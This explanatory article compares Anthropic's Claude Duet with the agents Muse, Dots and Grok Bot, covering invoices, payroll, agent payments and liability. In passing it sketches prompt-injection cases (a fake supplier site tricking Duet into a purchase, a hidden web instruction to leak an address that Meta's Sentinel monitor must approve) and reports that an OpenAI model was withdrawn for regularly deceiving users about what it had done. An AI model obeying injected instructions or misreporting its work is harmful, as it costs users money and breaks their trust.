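According to Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business*, small businesses produce 44% of US GDP and employ nearly half of private-sector workers, but have adopted AI more slowly than larger companies. Many use it only to chat. In *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI*, a post on Anthropic's blog, Ochman says this is because suppliers design most AI tools and training for large companies and well-funded startups. Anthropic sells AI tools to small businesses, so it has a commercial reason to describe them as behind.

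Anthropic's first attempt at small-business work, in May, was a Cowork plugin that works with QuickBooks, PayPal and similar services. The owner still had to start each job, so Duet, which is proactive, is a better fit for a business with no finance department to notice an overdue invoice.

Shao reported that by April more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic, twice as many as two months earlier. Duet offers some of the same administrative help to someone with a $20 subscription.

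### Five office jobs

Anthropic's examples for Duet include the five jobs below. Duet asks before it pays or signs, and most of the owner's decisions follow from that rule. The last column is a judgment about which mistake would do the most harm, since Anthropic has published no error rates for these jobs.

| Job | What Duet prepares | What the owner decides | Costliest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invoices in QuickBooks or Stripe | A list and draft reminders | Whom to chase, and how firmly | Chasing a good customer who has paid |
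| Payroll in Gusto | The hours and pay for review | Whether the hours are right | Paying someone too little |
| A job post for LinkedIn | The text of the post | Pay, requirements and whom to hire | Advertising the wrong pay |
| Agreements in Docusign | A summary, and the document ready to sign | Whether to accept the terms | Leaving a bad clause out of the summary |
| Missed messages in Slack and Gmail | A list and draft replies | What to promise | Overlooking a customer who is about to leave |

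Hiring is riskier than it seems. If Duet copies an old post offering $24 an hour for a job that now pays $21, the owner must pay more than planned or disappoint applicants. The owner may also have to publish the post themselves, because LinkedIn isn't among the 15 services pictured on Anthropic's product page.

With a contract, the most visible change may not be the most expensive. In Anthropic's sample brief, a customer wants 60 days to pay for a $410,000 renewal. If the old term was 30 days, the customer pays the whole sum at once and the business borrows at 8% a year, the extra month costs about $2,700:

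$410,000 × 8% × 30/365 ≈ $2,700

A new clause that lets the customer cancel at any time could cost the business a lot, and a short summary might barely mention it. The owner should read every changed clause in the contract itself before signing.

### An overdue invoice that the customer has paid

The figures in this example are invented. On Tuesday 10 November, Duet checks the café owner's QuickBooks account and finds three overdue catering invoices.

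| Invoice | Customer | Amount | Due | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | Law firm | $1,850 | 26 October | Not paid |
| 302 | Dental clinic | $2,400 | 31 October | Paid through Stripe on 5 November |
| 303 | School | $960 | 3 November | Not paid |

QuickBooks shows an invoice as open until someone, or an automatic rule, matches a payment to it. The clinic's payment has gone unmatched for an ordinary reason. Suppose Stripe keeps 2.9% plus 30 cents of each payment. It kept $69.90 of the clinic's $2,400, and $29.30 of a $1,000 deposit that another customer paid for a party. It then sent the rest to the café's bank in one transfer:

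($2,400 − $69.90) + ($1,000 − $29.30) = $3,300.80

No invoice is for $3,300.80, so the transfer remains unmatched in QuickBooks and invoice 302 still looks unpaid. If Duet relies on the list of overdue invoices, it will draft three reminders, and one will go to the clinic for an invoice it paid five days earlier.

Neither the approval request nor the classifier is likely to catch this, because the customer, address and amount all match the invoice. The bank statement is little help either, because $2,400 doesn't appear on it.

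Duet can catch the mistake by searching Stripe for payments from the clinic since the invoice date and comparing the invoice with the amount the clinic paid before fees. It would then find the $2,400 payment on 5 November. It should also check the invoice number, because a clinic that orders the same lunch every month might have been paying September's bill. If Duet matched on the amount alone, it could cancel a reminder that the owner ought to send.

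The owner can ask for this in advance: "Before you draft a reminder, search Stripe for payments from that customer since the invoice date. Compare the amount before fees and the invoice number. If you find a likely match, show it to me and don't write to the customer."

With that check, Duet drafts two reminders for a total of $2,810 instead of three for $5,210. The owner still decides what the reminders should say. If the school pays all its suppliers at the end of the month, a stern letter would achieve nothing. Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business*, a guide to Cowork, suggests asking for reminders that reflect each customer's payment history and asking to see the drafts before any are sent.

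Someone also has to match the clinic's payment in QuickBooks, or the invoice will turn up again at a later check. The Cowork guide leaves bookkeeping corrections to the owner and the accountant. That's sensible with Duet too, although Claude can now create invoices through its QuickBooks connector as well as read data, according to Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT*.

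Payments can also arrive after Duet drafts the reminders. If it drafts them at 6 a.m. and the owner approves them at 3 p.m., the law firm has had most of a working day to pay, so Duet should search Stripe again just before sending them.

### How one wrong number spreads through payroll

An unmatched invoice can also distort the payroll plan. Anthropic's guide includes a sample request for Cowork to check whether the next 30 days' cash will cover payroll, counting the money in QuickBooks, incoming PayPal payments and overdue invoices. Suppose the café has $10,500 in the bank and owes its staff $14,000. Adding the $5,210 of apparently overdue invoices gives $15,710, so the owner expects to have $1,710 left after payroll. But the clinic's payment is already in the bank balance, so this total counts it twice. The correct total is $13,310, which is $690 less than the café owes its staff.

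A mistake in the hours is harder to see because every later calculation can be correct. For example, a barista earns $20 an hour, or $30 for overtime beyond 40 hours a week. The barista works 38 hours one week, but someone types 48 into the timesheet, and Duet copies that number into the payroll. These figures are invented too, except for the 7.65% that US employers pay in Social Security and Medicare tax on ordinary wages.

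| | Correct | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 38 | 48 |
| Ordinary pay | $760.00 | $800.00 |
| Overtime pay | $0.00 | $240.00 |
| Gross pay | $760.00 | $1,040.00 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $58.14 | $79.56 |
| Cost to the business | $818.14 | $1,119.56 |

The ten extra hours cost $301.42, not $200, because eight of them count as overtime and the tax rises with the pay. The business also withholds too much tax from the barista. Comparing the hours with the work schedule and with the barista's recent weeks would reveal the error.

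If the owner spots the error before payday, correcting it takes a minute. After payday, the owner has to recover money from an employee who may have spent it, and correct the tax records. The opposite error, entering 28 hours instead of 38, costs the business less but leaves the barista $200 short on rent day, so the owner should check unusually low hours as carefully as unusually high ones.

More staff means more chances for such a slip. Anthropic has published a testimonial from Amin Ebrahimi, who owns Shahs of Kabob, a South Florida restaurant business with about 110 employees. If 1% of its timesheets contained an error, about one employee would be paid the wrong amount each payday. The testimonial is evidence that a restaurant owner has found a use for Duet. But Anthropic chose whom to feature, and one owner's account can't show how often Duet makes mistakes or whether it would save time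 in a business with four employees.

### How Duet pays for things

Duet can also buy business supplies, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026) reported on launch day. It pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, or Shop Pay, Shopify's equivalent.

Link describes a purchase by an agent in these steps:

1. The agent finds the item, goes to the checkout and sends Link a spend request, which states the most it may spend.
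2. The user approves the request with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey. A password isn't enough.
3. Link reserves the money on the user's card or other payment method and gives the agent a one-time card.
4. The agent pays with the one-time card, and Link charges the user the final price.

The one-time card is a virtual card, a card number with no plastic card. Neither Duet nor the shop gets the owner's real card number, so a thief who breaks into the shop's records can't steal it. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the virtual card can also carry limits on the amount, currency and merchant. A card that works only for $640 at the county's website would be of little use to anyone else.

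An agent doesn't always need a virtual card to make a purchase. Stripe says that Meta's agent Muse pays with the customer's saved payment method at the more than one million businesses that accept Link, and uses a virtual card elsewhere. Duet may well do the same, since Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* lists Anthropic among the agents that work with the wallet.

The user approves an amount, not a particular product. If Duet asks for $780 for cup lids and then orders the wrong size, the approval still covers the order. Users can guard against this by asking Duet for a link to the exact product and opening it before approving.

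An approved purchase can also fail at checkout. Before approving a second attempt, the owner should check the activity list in the Link app and the shop's order history, because the first order may still have gone through.

Shop, Shopify's shopping app, has a different default for personal agents such as OpenClaw, in which the agent fills in the checkout and the user pays. Users can instead set a budget and let the agent pay within it without asking each time. Anthropic requires Duet to ask before every payment, which should rule out the second option.

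### Spending caps

Link sets a daily spending limit that depends on the agent and the user's past purchases. It doesn't publish the amount, and users can't raise it. An owner who plans to have Duet order a $3,000 oven should find out early whether Link will allow it.

Link's pages are inconsistent about other details. According to its help page, every purchase needs approval, but its page for new users also offers a budget that an agent can spend freely. One answer on the help page gives users 30 minutes to approve a request, and another gives them 10. Anthropic's sample shows a permit payment with eight minutes left to approve it, which is consistent with either limit.

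With Shop Pay, the user sets a weekly, monthly or total budget for purchases the agent can make without approval. The agent first tries the card the user last used, then the other saved cards if that one fails. If an owner keeps business and personal cards in the same wallet, the agent could charge a business purchase to a personal card.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

In most cases, the user is responsible for an agent's purchases. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect the day before Duet's launch, treat a purchase by an agent as if the user had made it personally, even if the user didn't intend it, the agent ignored an instruction or the model invented a fact. Stripe makes an exception for its own technical failures.

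Link does offer some refunds, which it decides case by case. It pays back at most $500 per purchase, and the user has to apply within 120 days. Here is how the rules would apply to the $780 order of lids:

| What went wrong | Whom to contact | What Link may refund |
|---|---|---|
| Duet ordered the wrong size | The supplier, for a return | Nothing |
| The supplier sent the wrong size | The supplier | Link reviews the case if the supplier hasn't answered in 48 hours |
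| The supplier charged twice | The supplier, then Link | Up to $500 |
| The charge went through without the owner's approval | The supplier, then Link | Up to $500 |

The mistake in the first row is the kind an agent is most likely to make, and the owner has the least protection against it. If the supplier charges a 15% return fee and the owner spends $60 on shipping, the wrong lids cost $177. Link directs such complaints to the company behind the agent. But a July version of Anthropic's general terms makes users responsible for every action Claude takes for them, so complaining to Anthropic may not help the owner.

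An owner can still dispute a charge with the bank or card company, but the dispute may not succeed if the owner approved the order. Shop warns that users who dispute an agent's purchase may lose.

Stripe's terms are least clear about business use, which is what Anthropic built Duet for. They let people connect an agent to Link only for personal use unless Stripe agrees otherwise. But other parts allow for businesses using Link, and Anthropic's sample shows a café paying for a health permit with it. Stripe may have given Anthropic permission, but the terms don't mention Duet. An owner who expects to buy supplies regularly should ask Link's support team and keep the answer.

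Shop's rules for personal agents are stricter. They allow only personal use and forbid services that access a user's account in the background without the user directing the agent on their own device. An agent that runs in Anthropic's cloud would not fit these rules well. Shopify wrote them before Duet came out, though, and may have made separate arrangements with Anthropic.

The terms also don't specifically cover a purchase that results from prompt injection. Suppose a fake supplier's website tricks Duet into ordering from it, and the owner approves the amount. Stripe's wording about unintended purchases suggests that the owner would bear the loss, but Link also invites users to request refunds for charges they believe are fraudulent. Until someone tests this, a separate business card with a low limit is the safest to connect. It should be the only card in the Shop wallet, so a failed payment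 can't move to another card.

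## Choosing between Duet, Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and xAI's Grok Bot

A shop owner still on Duet's waitlist can look at three similar agents. Grok Bot, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), launched first, on 11 August 2026, followed by Meta's Muse on 8 September and OpenAI's Dots on 29 September.

### How Muse works

Muse is meant more for personal life than for office work. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can name their agent, give it an avatar and choose how it communicates. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives examples such as booking travel, getting more money for a used car and turning a recipe saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and makes suggestions unprompted, so it is proactive in the same sense as Duet.

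Like Duet, Muse runs on a cloud computer with its own browser. Meta has added a second agent, the Sentinel, to the same machine. Meta says the Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and asks the user for permission when necessary. If a web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's home address to a stranger, Muse might obey it, but the message would still need the Sentinel's approval.

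The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that the Sentinel distinguishes read access from write access. The distinction isn't always clear, because an agent can leak a secret just by opening a web address that contains it. The Sentinel needs safeguards for some read access too.

Muse pays through Link, the Stripe wallet that Duet also uses. Meta says Muse is the first agent with Link's purchase protections, which include free returns and cover for lost or damaged items on eligible purchases. In the earlier example of the wrong cup lids, $117 of the owner's $177 loss was the supplier's return fee, which the owner could avoid with free returns if the order were eligible.

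Meta says Muse is free for most of what people need, with subscriptions for heavier use. Users can opt out of training on their conversations, and Meta says it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems. It also promised a "Confidential VM" for later in 2026, which would encrypt everything on the cloud computer with a key that only the user holds. Meta says this would prevent even Meta from reading the data, which implies that it can read data in the standard version.

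### How Dots works

A Dot is an agent inside ChatGPT that remembers earlier work and continues over time. Shipper (2026) compared it to Muse and Grok Bot in *Vibe Check*. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary of the newsletter Ben's Bites, the user has one never-ending chat with the model GPT-6 Astra. When the user asks for something, the model opens separate chats in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, or in ChatGPT Work to do the job, and the Dot reports back.

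Talking to the Dot doesn't count toward the subscription's usage limits, but the chats it opens do. A user could therefore ask for progress reports without using any of their allowance, but a large forecast would still use some. With Duet, even background checks count toward the usage limits.

CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems among the jobs OpenAI intends Dots to do. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarizes a report in the newsletter Platformer on a test by its writer Casey Newton. Newton's Dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with the calendar and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding the office lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. The form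 suited an agent because the answers were scattered across several places and Newton could check them against the originals.

The same summary says that only paying ChatGPT users can get Dots. ClawBeat says that each Pro plan includes one Dot, so someone on a cheaper paid plan should check whether theirs does too. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let users control several.

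OpenAI charges for Dots through subscriptions, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn more when Muse's users buy more. This is a reason to compare prices before approving a purchase, though it doesn't prove that Muse will push people to spend.

### How Grok Bot works

Grok Bot gives the user a group of agents, called Bots. Each Bot has its own job, and Bots can message one another and hand over work. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes employees who put one Bot in charge of several specialist Bots, such as those for email, expenses and recruiting. The user teaches a Bot a job by doing it once while the Bot follows along and saves the steps as a routine.

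Bots sign in to websites much as a person would, so they can use a site that has no connector, such as a small supplier's ordering page. Working through a screen is usually slower and less reliable than using a connector.

SpaceXAI first offered the Grok Bot beta to subscribers on three of its more expensive plans. Ten days later, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) announced that other plans had been added. Version 1.0 followed on 2 November. Bots can now offer to take on work that nobody has assigned, and a team can share one, according to *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), which the company published under the name SpaceXSI.

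SpaceXAI's *Meet Grok Bot* lists three monthly plans. Premium costs $30, Super costs $100 for 3.5 times Premium's usage, and Ultra costs $200 for 12 times. The price of one Premium-sized allowance is therefore:

| Plan | Calculation | Price per Premium-sized allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $30 ÷ 1 | $30.00 |
| Super | $100 ÷ 3.5 | $28.57 |
| Ultra | $200 ÷ 12 | $16.67 |

Heavy users get a large discount, which Anthropic's plans don't give on weekly usage. SpaceXAI bills extra usage separately, and messages between Bots count as usage, so a busy group of Bots can cost more than the plan.

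Grok Bot also handles approvals differently. An automatic reviewer, Auto Review, checks each action. SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* says that most actions run without asking the user. If Auto Review finds that an action needs the user's decision, the Bot shows a card with the proposed action. The user can allow it once, refuse it, or choose "Always allow", which saves a rule so that similar actions run automatically. Users can also write rules in ordinary language, such as "Ask first before sending any external email."

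This design produces fewer requests than a fixed list and lets users decide what deserves their attention, but it depends more on users thinking ahead. Someone who presses "Always allow" to get through a busy afternoon may have forgotten the rule a month later. Users can also switch Auto Review off, which lets Bots act without any prior check.

The default rules for outgoing email and Slack messages are stricter. SpaceXAI's *Message and collaborate* says Bots draft these messages for the user to send, unless the user turns this off for a particular Bot.

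Payments need the most care. If the user saves a card in Grok Bot's vault, a Bot can use it at checkout without asking each time. In the Grok Bot app, the Bot can also see the card's number and security code. A fake shop that tricked the Bot could get a card number that works elsewhere. Link's one-time card would limit the loss. SpaceXAI advises people who want to approve every payment not to save the card.

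The company's shopping instructions describe a safer process, in which the Bot shows the items and total, and the user presses a button to pay. The two processes may apply to different kinds of purchase. Until that is clear, it is safest to assume the Bot can charge a saved card without asking.

### The four agents compared

All dates in the table are from 2026, and † marks a company's own claim. Some entries come from undated help pages.

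| | Duet | Muse | Dots | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Professionals and small-business owners† (21 Oct) | Anyone, with no technical experience† (8 Sept) | Paying ChatGPT users, mainly for work (29 Sept) | Working teams and individuals† (24 Nov) |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5† (21 Oct) | Muse Spark† (8 Sept) | GPT-6 Astra† (29 Sept) | Unknown. Cursor, a linked programming service, chooses it† (undated) |
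| Price and access | Included in Pro or Max, by waitlist† (late Nov) | Free for most uses, with paid plans for more† (8 Sept) | Paid ChatGPT plans; price unknown (29 Sept) | $30, $100 or $200 a month† (24 Nov) |
| Countries | US† (21 Oct) | US† (8 Sept); users in the US and Canada† (21 Oct) | Unknown | Unknown; phone calls in the US only† (12 Nov) |
| Checks on accounts | Every few hours† (23 Oct) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; "24/7" work† (24 Nov) |
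| Connected apps | Directory of more than 6,000 plugins and connectors (Oct) | Email and others; total unknown (8 Sept) | Email, calendars, Slack, Notion, Jira; total unknown (1 Oct) | Slack, Google, GitHub and others; total unknown† (undated) |
| Spending | Link or Shop Pay, with approval each time† (Oct) | Link, with approval; Shop Pay promised† (8 Sept) | Unknown | A saved card can pay without separate approval† (23 Nov) |
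| Actions that need approval | Payments, signatures, deletions, new accounts and at least some messages† (Oct) | Sensitive actions, such as emails and purchases† (8 Sept) | Unknown | Messages by default† (12 Nov); others if Auto Review or a user's rule requires it† (23 Nov) |
| Treatment of data | User controls training on chats; no training on connected-app data† (undated) | Training opt-out; no sharing with ad systems† (8 Sept) | Unknown | Training opt-out; data storage required† (23 Nov) |

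According to secondary reports, Muse checks accounts about every 30 minutes and Dots works with more than 4,000 apps. The table omits both figures because they are unconfirmed, and Meta's launch page gives no interval for Muse's checks. Even if both are right, they don't show how well an agent judges what matters or whether it connects to the few services a particular user needs.

Grok Bot's "24/7" availability also doesn't mean that it checks constantly, since a Bot may look at a mailbox only when its routine starts.

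### How many people use them

Muse has the clearest usage figures. On Meta's earnings call on 21 October, the day Duet launched, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks. Shao reported that about a quarter of them used it each day. That is roughly 2.5 million daily users, which is a lot for such a new product.

A daily share of 25% doesn't show how many people keep using Muse. The same 2.5 million could use it every day while the rest have given up, or all 10 million could use it about once every four days. Figures for how many people still use Muse a month after setting it up would distinguish between these cases.

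Some users are clearly letting Muse buy things. Fortune, where Shao works, reported in a headline the next day that demand was so high Zuckerberg had to get Stripe to raise credit limits.

SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) claimed on 3 September that thousands of organisations had adopted the product and that customers had created millions of Bots in a few weeks. One person can create many Bots, so the number of Bots doesn't show how many people use them. The same announcement gave enterprise customers two weeks of free usage, and some may have stopped using the product when that period ended.

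CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* described Muse and Dots as already popular with consumers by 23 October. Any user count for Duet would be hard to compare with Muse's because Anthropic decides how many people to admit, so a low number could reflect either a slow waitlist or a lack of interest.

### Incidents at the companies behind them

In July 2026, a month before Grok Bot came out, a security researcher reported that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's programming agent, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the uploads appeared to stop soon after the findings came out, without users installing an update.

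SpaceXAI replied that it never kept code from customers whose agreements ruled out data retention. It promised to delete everything other users had already uploaded. Axios pointed out that deletion doesn't fully solve the problem for developers whose code contained passwords or access keys, because someone might already have seen them. Those developers may need to replace the keys.

The incident shows that an agent can complete its task correctly while copying far more data than it needs, and that a user would be unlikely to notice this from the finished work. Grok Build is a separate product from Grok Bot, so the incident doesn't show that Grok Bot has the same fault.

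On 28 September, just before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that OpenAI's executives spent part of the next day reassuring people that Dots would use GPT-6 Astra, which the company says is much better aligned.

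OpenAI found the fault and withheld the model, which counts partly in its favour. The episode also shows why honest reporting matters so much in a background agent. If an agent reports that it has cancelled a hotel room when it hasn't, the user may not find out until the bill arrives. Users of any of the four agents are safer checking for the hotel's own confirmation.

fig.blue raised a concern about Muse's design. Muse stores passwords where the agent can't read them, but the agent could still enter them on an untrustworthy site. fig.blue doesn't report that this has happened, and contrasts Muse with Duet, which had never asked for a password. The difference may be smaller for other users, since Duet does have an encrypted form for website passwords and could need it for sites without a connector.

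### Was Duet a defensive launch?

Shao's argument for a defensive launch is that an assistant combining a person's email, calendar and preferences could become the first place they turn when they need something done. Without one, Anthropic might lose those requests even from people who prefer Claude.

Duet's timing and terms are consistent with this. It came out 43 days after Muse and 22 days after Dots. It costs existing subscribers nothing extra and keeps their Claude setup, so they have less reason to try a competitor.

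Anthropic had already released most of Duet's parts, including Cowork and Claude Tag, before the first of these rivals came out in August. Dotson reported that Duet's team was using the app to build Duet, but didn't say when that began.

Duet's weaknesses also count against the idea that Anthropic was copying Muse. Duet gives lower priority to personal errands such as booking tickets, which are among the main things Meta advertises. Dots is a closer competitor because it also concentrates on work. But 22 days is very little time to conceive, test and release a response to it, although Anthropic could have known before the launch that OpenAI was working on an agent.

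The waitlist is harder to interpret, because a company that fears losing subscribers would normally want to give them all the new product quickly, and Anthropic has kept most of them waiting. It may still have hoped that announcing the product early would persuade some to stay.

The release history makes it likely that Anthropic would have built Duet even without competitors. Competition may have influenced the release date, and perhaps the decision to release the app while it was still experimental. Product dates alone can't settle the question, but Anthropic's internal schedule from before September could.

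### A shop owner

Suppose the owner needs help with invoices before the holiday season. Duet suits the job because it connects to QuickBooks and similar services, and it asks before every payment, but the owner can't know when an invitation will arrive. Grok Bot is open to anyone who pays $30 a month, and it would suit a shop whose suppliers have old-fashioned websites with no connector.

The choice also depends on who else will use the agent. A team can share a Grok Bot, while Duet works for one person. But the apps and files that the owner adds to a shared Bot work in every teammate's chat, so if the Bot can open the payroll account, the weekend assistant in effect can too.

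If a Grok Bot routine asks for approval at 2 a.m., the request expires at 2:30, and the owner has to ask the Bot to try again in the morning. For an owner who mostly buys supplies online, Muse's free returns may matter more than better bookkeeping. Dots did well with a bookkeeper's questions in Newton's test, but before connecting the shop's accounts, the owner should find out what it does without asking for approval.

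### A consultant with confidential clients

Grok Bot is a poor fit for a consultant who advises two competing companies and needs to keep their documents separate, even if the consultant creates one Bot for each client. All of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, including its files and signed-in browser sessions, and deleting a Bot doesn't remove the files. SpaceXAI warns against treating separate Bots as a security boundary.

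Duet's channels can limit access to code, as fig.blue found, but they can also refer to one another. Muse's separate computer keeps other people's agents away from the consultant's data, but it doesn't keep two clients' files apart if the consultant connects both. A Dot's single long conversation might also make it easy to mix up two projects, although OpenAI may have controls that prevent this.

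The consultant also has to consider what the company running the agent can see and where the data is kept. Muse's Confidential VM would be the most useful feature for limiting what the company can see if it works as Meta describes, so a consultant should check whether it is available before connecting client files to Muse. SpaceXAI's *Teams and enterprises* says each member's cloud computer is in the US, which could breach a contract that requires a client's data to stay in Europe.

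The consultant would need to read those contracts before choosing an agent. If a client forbids sharing its documents with outside services, turning off model training won't satisfy the agreement. The consultant could still use any of the four agents for invoices and travel without connecting client folders.

### A parent planning travel

For planning a family holiday, Muse is the closest match because Meta designed it for personal tasks, including travel, and it is free to try. It also works in WhatsApp, where many families make their plans. OpenAI also lists travel arrangements among Dots' uses. Duet could check the dates against school events and work meetings, but the parent may have to make the bookings.

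Grok Bot can phone a business, for example to reserve a table, and shows a live transcript of the call. The parent approves each call before it starts. The Bot can call only US businesses, so this would help with a trip to Florida but not one to Portugal.

With any of these agents, the parent should check the names, dates and cancellation terms before paying, since one wrong letter in a child's name can cause trouble at the airport. Muse's purchase protections cover only eligible purchases, which may not include a non-refundable flight. The parent can also spend a few minutes typing passport numbers directly into the airline's website to keep them out of the agent's memory.

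## What reviewers and early users have reported

Few people have written about using Duet, because Anthropic decides who gets access. Most press coverage from October describes the announcement. Anthropic has also released testimonials, and a handful of people have described their own experience with the app.

| Kind of report | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Launch coverage | What Anthropic has promised, and which terms deserve attention | The journalist may never have used the app |
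| Testimonials | That Duet suits at least one person or business | Anthropic chose whom to feature |
| Users' own accounts | Faults and habits that appear only in real work | Each covers one person's work |

### How the press presented the launch

Many outlets wrote mainly about the competition, as in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* (2026) and Slashdot's *Anthropic Takes On Muse With Claude Duet* (2026). The Slashdot post linked to a report in The Verge and repeated Anthropic's own description of the app. Tom's Guide, in *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent can manage your work*, was impressed by the number of connected apps. CBS News told its personal finance readers about "autonomous actions" and included a video on the risks of trusting agents with money and data. Articles that rely on the same announcement don't provide independent evidence of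 how well Duet works.

Outlets emphasised different facts about Duet's cost. The Stochastic Parrot, which compared 15 outlets on launch night, found that 9to5Mac, DigitalToday, VentureBeat and 36Kr had reported that background checks use up the subscription's allowance. Others emphasised that Duet carries no extra fee. Both are true, but the first matters more to a Pro subscriber who already reaches the weekly limit. If that person has to move up to the Max plan because of Duet, they will pay an extra $80 a month.

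The outlets also disagreed about whether Duet is "always-on", as Every's headline put it, or an app that checks accounts every few hours. The disagreement is partly about definition. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers published three weeks after the launch, defines them as agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act. An agent can fit that definition and still check the inbox only a few times a day. Shao gave the clearest account two days later, explaining that the interval results from usage limits.

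The coverage mostly treated Duet's approval requests as a safeguard. The Verge reported that Duet asks before payments and deletions. VentureBeat, 36Kr and Kingy AI added that users can't watch Duet's browser. An approval request therefore shows users the last step of a job but not the web pages that led Duet to it. Launch-day journalists had a harder time judging whether the requests become a nuisance, since that takes days of use.

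### Testimonials and Anthropic's own staff

One testimonial comes from the owner of Shahs of Kabob, the kind of business Anthropic had in mind. But another comes from Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, who has described using Duet on walks.

Duet plausibly works well for someone out on a walk, since the user only has to send a message and the work happens in the cloud. But Cherny knows far more than most customers about what Claude can and can't do, so probably gives it clearer instructions and fewer tasks that are beyond it. Cherny also has an obvious interest in the product's success.

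Duet's results are also hard to check on a walk. Someone can ask Duet to prepare a sales forecast while out, but can't easily compare its figures with the accounts on a phone screen. They could also easily miss a wrong recipient or an old price in an approval request. An owner who wants to copy Cherny's habit could give Duet tasks while walking and leave the approvals until they are back at a desk.

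Dotson reports that Duet's team uses the app to build Duet, which is similar evidence. Engineers who use their product every day find many of its faults, but mostly those that affect engineers. For example, they are less likely to notice if Duet misreads a catering invoice.

### A programmer's first week

The most detailed independent account is the fig.blue post of 29 October by Nathan, who states that it was "written by a human" with no connection to Anthropic. Nathan gave Duet programming work spread over several GitHub repositories. The post doesn't say how long Nathan had used the app, but Duet opened on 21 October, so it was about eight days at most unless Nathan had early access.

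Nathan had made a serious effort with Muse, Dots and NanoClaw, another personal assistant, and didn't want to like Duet. But Duet was the first that felt "more useful than tedious" to Nathan. By the end of the post, it was already replacing most of Nathan's other AI workflows.

In his review, Nathan says he thinks Duet prioritizes replying quickly over everything else, even when the request needs work in the background. Quick replies make the app pleasant to use, but they don't show that Duet finishes jobs sooner. For example, a café owner could get an answer in two seconds and still wait an hour for the dashboard they requested.

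The speed may also not last if Anthropic admits many more people without adding capacity.

Nathan's second reason is the channels, which solve a common problem with running several agents. Nathan disliked having to remember which agent was working on what, and suspected that some had done brilliant work that nobody looked at. With Duet, the coding happens in the cloud, in the project's channel. Nathan usually lets the desktop app reach local machines only at the end, for testing and release.

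Nathan also liked that Duet keeps its answers short, as Muse and Dots do. All three can respond to a message with an emoji. Muse tended to give everything a thumbs up, while Duet used emoji to confirm instructions instead of writing a reply. This is a small benefit, but someone who sends 30 messages a day will appreciate having fewer replies to read. But short replies leave out assumptions, so users should ask for a fuller report when the job involves money or figures.

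Finally, Duet's restraint about passwords counted for something with Nathan, who had grown tired of assistants that did little until they had them.

### The faults that users have found

fig.blue reports two glitches. Threads sometimes ran without appearing in the app, and a repository sometimes failed to attach to the agent that Nathan had given it to.

The hidden threads are the more worrying of the two. Users can't correct or stop a job they don't know is running, and it may keep using the subscription's allowance. Hidden threads also undermine what Nathan liked best about Duet, not having to keep track of agents. Duet's top level has an overview of all the channels, so asking it to list everything running might reveal a missing thread, though Nathan doesn't mention trying this.

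Nathan suspects that the second glitch is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. If he is right, the agent sometimes starts work before the system has finished giving it access to the code, which would explain why the fault comes and goes. The failure is also fairly safe, because the agent ends up with too little access rather than too much.

Nathan was disappointed to find that Duet only turns speech into text, and thought Dots much better for spoken conversation. This is consistent with Cherny's experience, because dictating "move my three o'clock" on a walk needs only accurate transcription, while talking through a difficult reply to a client needs an assistant that speaks back.

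The launch-day reviews show signs of a more basic disappointment. The Stochastic Parrot mentions two hands-on reviews that considered whether an agent has to nudge the user to count as proactive, which suggests Duet stayed quieter than at least one reviewer expected. The reviewers probably got access from Anthropic before the waitlist opened to the public. They had very little time with Duet, and it may have stayed quiet simply because nothing needed attention.

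### What nobody outside Anthropic has described in detail

Nathan's review, the fullest account of Duet, doesn't discuss the morning brief, email, calendars, invoices or payments. It describes an organised set of programming agents that respond to requests. Anthropic's main claim is that Duet has the judgment to decide what a busy person needs to know, but the review doesn't show whether it does, for example whether it would notice an unhappy client.

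The gap is larger because programmers are not Duet's main audience. Nathan acknowledges that Duet probably suits this kind of work especially well and that Muse may suit other people better.

Mistakes are also easier to catch and undo in programming than in office work. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and go back to the previous version, but an office worker can't take back an email sent to the wrong client.

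### People who can't get in

Some of the people most interested in Duet can't review it because they don't have access. Vonk (2026), in *I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own*, writes from the Netherlands, where Duet isn't available. Vonk wanted one conversation for research, writing, AI news and wine, with an assistant that remembers yesterday's questions, and decided to build it from Claude's existing features.

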